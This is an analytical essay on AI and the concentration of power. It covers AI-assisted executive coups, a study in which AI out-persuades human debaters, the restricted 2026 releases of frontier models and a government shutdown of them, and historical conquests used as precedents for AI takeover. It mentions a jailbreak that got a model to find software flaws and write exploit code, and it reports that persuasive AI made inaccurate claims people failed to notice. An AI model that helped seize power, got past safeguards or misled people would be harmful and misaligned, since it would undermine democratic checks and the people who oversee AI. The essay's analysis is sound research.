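Forethought thinks AI project leaders, heads of state and military officials are most likely to stage a coup with AI. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. He considers executive coups rare, but more realistic in a mature democracy than military ones, and gives Venezuela as an example of a fairly healthy democracy that became authoritarian this way.

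An executive coup usually involves years of manoeuvring between the leader and the courts, the legislature and the opposition, and good advice could help at many points. Better planning might help a leader choose which allies to win over and which disputes to postpone. Better persuasion might produce bigger election victories and so a more compliant legislature. Legal advice might help the leader find gaps in constitutional safeguards, or powers that the government already has but rarely uses. Forethought points out that governments leave many powers unused because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would make it easier to enforce the law selectively against opponents.

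Much of this looks like ordinary politics. Leaders have always hired strategists and lawyers, and Forethought concedes that some misuse would be hard to tell apart from legal lobbying. But the gap between the leader's advice and everybody else's would be larger than before. Davidson says a leader would gain a big advantage by controlling powerful AI and denying similar systems to opponents. An opposition party with an equally good adviser could recognise the plan and prepare for it.

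Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether a leader could carry out an executive coup with exclusive access to advice and nothing else. He thought the most obvious step would be to ask the AI how to get systems loyal to the leader into the army and the government. Without those systems, the leader would need something much more speculative, such as AI that could quickly design and build new weapons in automated factories. But a leader who already had an army of loyal robots would hardly need brilliant advice, because the strategy would be obvious.

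### Advice and the people who carry it out

The argument about loyal robots is a separate one about labour. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the administration, and workers to produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where widespread dissatisfaction led a military government to hand back power. If AI systems and robots could do all this work, a ruler would no longer need anyone's consent.

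It helps to separate two ways of overcoming refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, that each has a 99% chance of going along with it, and that one refusal is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An excellent adviser might find better arguments and raise each person's chance of cooperating to 99.9%, which brings the plan's chance up to 37%. Automation could instead cut the number of people to ten. Even if each of them is as reluctant as before, the chance that nobody refuses is now 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. (In reality people watch each other, so one person's refusal makes the next more likely.)

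Exclusive advice does not by itself reduce the number of people a ruler needs. To need fewer people, the ruler must have machines that can do their work, enough of these machines in the right institutions, and control over whom the machines obey. This could happen even in a country where everybody had equally good AI advisers, if the army bought robots that obeyed the president personally. Evidence that an AI gives superb advice is therefore only weak evidence that rulers will soon be able to do without their citizens.

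The argument about taxpayers has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue often pay little attention to their citizens, which political scientists call the resource curse, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discusses Norway, an exception with a lot of oil and a healthy democracy. Norway may have escaped because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived, or because oil supplies only about 30% of its revenue, by her rough figures, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Established democracies could be fairly optimistic about AI if strong institutions are what protected Norway, but they should worry if the share of revenue is what matters, because she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

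### How persuasive AI already is

Strategic advice is hard to test in an experiment, but persuasion is easier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, not told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead.

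The human persuaders included skilled competitors and professionals as well as ordinary members of the public. Some were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

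| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. The AI's lead over debaters in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance. Making the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater reduced its lead much more, and it then did no better than the coached debaters.

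The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from making more factual claims. It normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very bad at noticing which partners were making things up.

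In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If a campaign held one such conversation with 5% of voters, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points that day, and by about 0.1 points some months later. The initial shift might decide a very close vote if the conversations were well timed. It would not give the campaign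 lasting control over what a country believes, although nobody yet knows what effect many repeated conversations would have.

There are other reasons for caution. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes typing to a political campaign. People may do better against an AI face to face, and a trusted friend may do better than either a debater or an AI.

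The study's main limitation on the question of exclusive access is that it compared AI with people and wasn't designed to compare a secret model with a public one. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which any campaign could use. If AI's advantage comes mostly from writing many claims quickly, a cheap model may have most of that advantage, and a monopoly on the best model may add little.

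Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a contest have equal access to the best AI, the company that developed it can influence the result by deciding which positions the model can be used to argue for. For example, a developer would have political influence without keeping anything secret if its model helped with one party's leaflets but not the other's.

### Why good advice may not be enough

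A perfect plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Hadshar accepts this in her article for 80,000 Hours, writing that having very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". This applies most to an outsider, or to an AI company with no army and few friends in government. Advice is more useful to a president, who already has ministries and police forces that usually do what he asks, at least until he asks for something his staff consider plainly illegal.

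Politics is also very hard to predict, and more intelligence may not help much. Davidson partly agrees. He told AXRP that AI models learn persuasion from huge numbers of conversations that show what works, but have much less to learn from about political strategy, which plays out over years in a complicated society. He expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics.

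A leader would not need to predict everything, because even a modest advantage could matter a lot if it applied in every political fight. Suppose he faces ten separate fights and must win at least eight to escape all serious checks on his power. If each is an even contest, his chance is about 5%. Advice that raises his chance in each fight to 60% triples that to about 17%, and at 70% it reaches 38%. But the fights would not be separate, because opponents learn from a defeat and may unite after it.

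Those opponents would probably have AI as well. This is the strongest reason for doubt at the moment, while several companies sell similar models, and Forethought itself says that wide access would let different groups restrain each other. Hadshar responds that access to the same model would not make people equal. She told 80,000 Hours that someone with more money can run more copies of it and get more work done. A newspaper with a subscription, for example, might understand what the government was doing but lack the computing power to keep up. Hadshar also expects significant gaps between developers even without an intelligence explosion.

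Armies are among the institutions meant to prevent this. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that they adopt new technology slowly enough for people to notice a dangerous system. Hadshar thought the slowness might make things worse, because an army that had put off AI for years would have little practice in checking it and might then buy a lot of it in a hurry to keep up with a rival. If one developer were far ahead, the army might also have to inspect that developer's products using the developer's own AI.

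Her reply shows how the safeguards could fail, but gives little idea of how likely that is. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He worries that concentrated power could be the default, since the best models need ever larger data centres, but he thinks voters, legislators and institutions can still choose otherwise. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he applies this to the government, safety-minded companies and the AI itself. He credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, noting that its presidents were not all saints or geniuses.

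### Power without a coup

Hadshar and Davidson both take coups seriously, but Hadshar doubts that a dramatic seizure of power is the main thing to watch for. She puts more weight on wealth and on whether people can understand what is happening around them. In the future she described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue and nobody loses the vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems run by large technology companies, and these systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Most people have no work and live on payments from the state, so they vote for whoever offers the most. A few others control foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

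In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the voters would keep their formal authority but lose their real authority, and no single event would reveal the loss to them. A court can overturn the cancellation of an election, but it would have trouble remedying a million slightly slanted answers to questions about the candidates.

Qureshi objected that usefulness to the economy is not the only reason people have political rights. Retired and unemployed people vote too, and citizens would be outraged if anyone tried to take that right away. Hadshar agreed that such values matter to some degree, but replied that most of the world's people do not live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a say might change quickly once AI wrote much of what people read. She also thought that the ability to strike protects people more reliably than the goodwill of their rulers.

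This future depends not only on exclusive advice but also on AI having replaced most human work and a few organisations having much better systems than everyone else. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range.

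## Who was given access to the strongest AI models in 2026

During 2026 a few dozen organisations, and later a few hundred, could use some of the strongest AI models while everyone else waited or used a limited version. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose those organisations themselves, but for part of June the US government made the final decision. The usual reason for restricting access was computer security, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people exploit them as well as fix them.

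### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers of these three programs had fixed those flaws by the time of the announcement.

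Anthropic picked the first users itself. The launch partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model with defenders, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard about the project. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million per organisation if split equally.

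Anthropic faced a problem much like Arrow's with the flaws that nobody had fixed yet. If it described them, attackers could use the descriptions, but if it kept quiet, nobody could check that it had found anything. For many of these flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. It is practically impossible to find another text that gives the same string. Until Anthropic publishes the text, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real. After that, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April.

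By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by their own rating, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. A small town's hospital would probably not qualify, although it might benefit if the company that writes its software did. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the best security tools, but only about 200 now had them, or at most one in a thousand.

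Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. So the restriction would only help if defenders fixed enough flaws before then. The slow part was now verifying, reporting and fixing the flaws the model found, which Anthropic wrote that people were struggling to do. If they could fix 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws each month (an invented rate), 4,000 would remain after six months and none after ten. Under those conditions, a partner could shorten the list by helping to write repairs, since only searching for more flaws would lengthen it.

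### The June shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic therefore sold most of the model's capabilities to the public and withheld mainly the ability to attack computer systems.

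Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that one minor finding had led the government to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

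Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but he gave Anthropic no technical details. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

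According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic wanted that result, but outsiders could repeat the test on models that were already on sale. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the same department had thought the original safeguards too weak. The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to take them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

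The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The annex named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained off for everybody else until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

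### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also on 26 June. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would start with a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. There were about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI supplied names and officials responded to them.

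OpenAI's own tests gave less reason for such a narrow release. Sol had found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not produced a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level in its safety rules. The company agreed to the request as the quickest route to a wide release, but said this sort of screening should not become normal because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

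The request stemmed from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order required federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners for early access. The agencies had not yet designed the scheme, so OpenAI and the government improvised.

| Release | Who chose the users | Published standard | How long others waited |
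|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software | Nine weeks for Fable 5, a newer model with the riskiest abilities blocked |
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | Anthropic | A successful attack on its code could be catastrophic | One week for Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | None | Five days for the return of Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | OpenAI, with government approval | None | Some weeks, by OpenAI's plan |

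### Whether a conversation is an export

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it was unclear whether they also covered a person typing questions to a model on an American server. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or weights. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access alone did not count as a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

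The department's best reply might be that a patient foreign competitor could extract some of the technology by training a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where the rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out much of the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make the program a controlled release, distillation probably shouldn't make a conversation one either.

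Lutnick had also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to every foreign national. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

The way the department made the decision drew almost as much criticism. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that such letters need no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call, but he would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand.

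Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties had already written to Lutnick asking what standard he had used, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Without those answers, a developer could not tell whether its next model would also be restricted.

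### Security and favouritism

The security argument for Project Glasswing is fairly strong. A flaw in widely used software is very useful to an attacker until somebody fixes it, and the fix protects every user, including those who never had access to the model. Releasing Mythos Preview to everybody would have given attackers access at the same time as defenders, leaving defenders no head start in finding and fixing flaws.

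The same argument is much weaker for the June order, because the order also took the model away from defenders. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to reverse it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order would also have achieved little if foreign governments could find equally good models elsewhere. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two evaluations that found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. However, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Both claims could be true if the evaluators tested only publicly available models.

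Critics complained of favouritism because the government could now decide which companies got the best tools, and which developers could sell them, without publishing criteria or allowing appeals. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut the president's strategy of winning an AI race through innovation. He also blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for bringing on the scrutiny by describing Mythos to officials as something like a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). But some business leaders wanted the government involved as long as it set clear rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported regulation but found it hard to build companies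 around "a moving target".

Early access could have helped the chosen companies in a few ways. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers, and a competitor outside Glasswing had to work with weaker tools. Mythos Preview was also the best model at general programming by Anthropic's own measurements, so a partner might have been tempted to use it for ordinary products, although Anthropic had supplied it for finding and fixing flaws. But the partner list doesn't look like simple favouritism by Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop competing models, and both were on it. (They also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them.)

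The developers stood to lose from restricted release. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a developer earns back much of the cost of a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If Fable 5 would otherwise have stayed at the frontier for six months, Anthropic would have lost about a tenth of that time in 19 days of restriction. Ball also said that investors are paying for enormous data centres on the assumption that the whole world will be able to buy the service, and that nobody would build them for 100 approved companies.

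### Sharing the results without the model

A developer can avoid choosing who gets to use a model by keeping it private and publishing its output, as OpenAI did in October with 722 mathematical manuscripts. Mathematicians could examine the arguments without access to the model, although reading hundreds of manuscripts takes a long time.

Anthropic also had an unreleased mathematical model. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one of the company's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, using a version of Claude that was unavailable to outsiders. Experts still have to check whether the proof is correct, but they can do that without using Claude.

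Publishing everything is harder when an answer could help attackers. On 30 November Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new theoretical method for attacking some of the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic had again used unreleased models, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The method would need a far better quantum computer than anyone is known to have, and both Anthropic and outside cryptographers thought it had little practical effect for now.

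Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main codebreaking agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but it did not describe them. It told the agencies responsible for national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) and to isolate and monitor any system they could not upgrade immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies urged everyone else to upgrade as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something important but could not yet give details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*.

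Some cryptographers suspected that the companies had found something more serious than the method Anthropic had published. The NSA and two other government bodies issued another statement, saying that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. A bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption had to choose between an alarming message and a reassuring one, without seeing the evidence behind either. Those who had seen the evidence held much of the real authority over that decision, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Their authority was limited because American and British officials already wanted organisations to finish the same upgrade by the start of 2031, so the bank had good reasons to start even if it ignored the secret evidence.

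The briefed companies may have been able to protect their own systems earlier than others. But they urged everyone else to upgrade almost immediately, which would be surprising for a company trying to keep an advantage over its competitors.

Developers may share even less in future. In November more than two dozen people told Mills that the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was growing (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. One compromise was to offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. People would get some of the benefits without being able to ask the models any question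 they chose. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Internal use would also make it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do. In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work inside the company as assessors. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

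### Who kept an advantage

By late 2026 the restricted and public versions of Anthropic's best model differed little outside a few fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and the public version 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the public version's safeguards intervene. Anthropic published a cybersecurity score only for the restricted version, so the gap there is probably much larger. OpenAI may divide its models similarly, since Anthropic's comparison takes OpenAI's cybersecurity score from GPT-6 Cyber and most of OpenAI's other scores from GPT-6 Astra.

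Getting the restricted version had also become easier. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners privately, but from October any security team could apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic ran a similar programme for life scientists, and it still decided who qualified for both. The price fell by about two thirds, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

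There is no public evidence that any recipient turned early access into lasting market or political power. The known benefit is that partners found software flaws, and repairing those helps everyone who uses the software. The lack of evidence only weakly suggests that early access is harmless, because companies rarely explain how they got ahead of a competitor, and eight months is a short time for market share to change and for anyone to trace the cause. The restrictions also focused on computer security, and a partner with sole use of a model that designed better batteries might have gained much more.

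The US government, which controlled access rather than waiting for it, has the best claim to a lasting gain. By the time Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic had promised to let officials test important new models before release, assign staff to the government's priorities and provide computing power for its research. Anthropic was already doing some of this voluntarily. But Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary scheme. The legal doubts about those tools remained unresolved.

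Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove noted that the possibility of another shutdown was a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The company had still gone public by December, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

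## The Spanish conquests and the East India Company

The restricted releases of 2026 were too recent to show whether privileged access to AI leads to lasting power, but the outcomes of two much older cases are known. In the sixteenth century, small Spanish expeditions overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, and from 1757 the East India Company, a London trading firm, came to govern most of India. Private investors paid for both, and in both the newcomers had some skills and knowledge that the people they came to rule lacked.

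### Small forces, large empires

In 2014 a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed what a decisive strategic advantage might look like. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Joshua Fox suggested the Spanish in America, because a few hundred men had conquered a large empire on two occasions. Daniel Kokotajlo developed the idea in March 2020 in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that a small force could sometimes conquer a large part of the world with technology, strategy and diplomacy only somewhat better than its opponents'. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

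Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in the emperor's own palace and governed through him. This lasted until a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest Cortés because his expedition was illegal. He defeated the force and recruited the survivors.

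By the middle of 1520 the capital had risen against the Spaniards, and they fought their way out at night with heavy losses. The Spaniards sheltered in Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, and started a general revolt. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had just swept through the empire, and the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and seized him. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, one of the puppet rulers the Spaniards installed, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements but could not retake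 Cuzco. The Spaniards did not complete their conquest until 1572.

Kokotajlo found his third case by predicting that it would exist and then searching for it. In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, which is a slight overstatement. Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca but failed to capture Aden that year, so Portugal could not close the Red Sea to its competitors. He also served a king, unlike Cortés and Pizarro, who led private ventures.

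| | Cortés, Mexico | Pizarro, Peru | Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Weapons | New to the defenders | New to the defenders | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 by 1521 | Some Inca generals and their followers | Yes, in many battles |
| Epidemic | Yes, during the war | Yes, before he arrived | No |
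| Gain | An empire | An empire | A chain of ports |

### What the Spaniards knew

The Spaniards' weapons helped them, but had limits. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given in June 2020, Kokotajlo said that their early guns took two minutes to reload and that they did most of their fighting with swords. Many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo also doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered the country if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

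He concludes that the remaining factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. Pizarro seems to have learned from Cortés. By 1532 the Spaniards had known for 13 years that capturing an emperor could paralyse his government, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Moctezuma.

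The Spaniards' record of what had worked elsewhere is the closest that either conquest comes to exclusive access to insight, since their opponents were facing the tactic for the first time. An AI system that had studied every known coup might give its user similar help. But a modern government can also study past coups, and it would not have to wait for news to cross a continent.

Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which people obey whoever they expect others to obey. Each victory brings new allies, who help to win the next one. Cortés's force grew from 500 to very roughly 100,000 in 25 months, which is equivalent to doubling about every three months, and about 99% of the people in the final army were not Spanish. In a process like this, a small difference in skill can determine whether a commander gains slightly more followers than he loses in each fight, and so whether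 he can end up with an empire or with no followers.

The commanders who failed are easy to forget. Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He said this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. One commander who failed was Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier come to arrest Cortés. In 1528 he led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons and background as Cortés had, and only four of them reached Mexico. He found no emperor to capture and no large empire whose subjects wanted to rebel.

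### Allies, disease and civil war

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo's post, argued that the main cause of the American conquests was disease, citing books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and influenza, which the peoples of the Americas lacked. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his successor, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro found on arrival. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where many societies had weapons no better than the Aztecs' but were immune to Old World diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to protect against malaria.

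Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and added the caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war.

But Albuquerque's success also gives Barnett some support. His small force, which had no epidemic to help it, won harbours that it could supply by sea, while the two forces helped by epidemics won empires. Three cases can't settle the matter, especially since Albuquerque's opponents also had gunpowder and he was not trying to conquer whole countries. Smallpox can't explain how Cortés took Moctezuma hostage, because it had not yet reached the capital. It explains more of the final victory in 1521, although it killed many of Cortés's allies as well.

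The allies have a strong claim to the victory. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* by the historian Matthew Restall, argued that it is a mistake to treat the indigenous peoples as one side. Many were hostile to each other and looked for partners against whichever local power was strongest. The Tlaxcalans might reasonably have thought they were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy, and they kept a favoured status afterwards. Direct Spanish control took much longer to establish, and for years the Spaniards governed largely through existing local rulers and systems of tribute.

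Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' own letters and memoirs present the invasion as a just war and treat the local people as childlike. A reader who relies on them will probably overestimate the invaders' cleverness and underestimate that of their allies.

In the 2014 discussion, Kokotajlo replied to the point about allies that an AI could use them too, for example by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. That is possible, but the role of allies means that the Spanish lead did not supply most of the force. The lead made a few hundred strangers attractive partners in conflicts that had started without them, and helped them take control afterwards. Another participant doubted that the Spaniards had a decisive strategic advantage. Cortés came close to losing everything in 1520, so it is hard to call his advantage decisive except in hindsight.

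It is also hard to say exactly how long the Spaniards' lead lasted. They lost the advantage of surprise within months, and Manco Inca's victories show that people soon learned to beat Spanish troops. But by then the Spaniards had removed the emperors, taken control of the capitals and opened the way for reinforcements from Europe, and their opponents learned too late to undo this. Resistance lasted much longer than most retellings suggest. By one reader's account, the last indigenous rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

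### From a trading charter to Bengal's taxes

The East India Company took far longer than the Spanish to turn its first advantage into an empire. Elizabeth I chartered it on the last day of 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also let the Company found colonies and wage war, according to a 2026 New York Times essay by the historian William Dalrymple, which also appeared in DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. But for its first 150 years it was mainly a business that bought spices and textiles.

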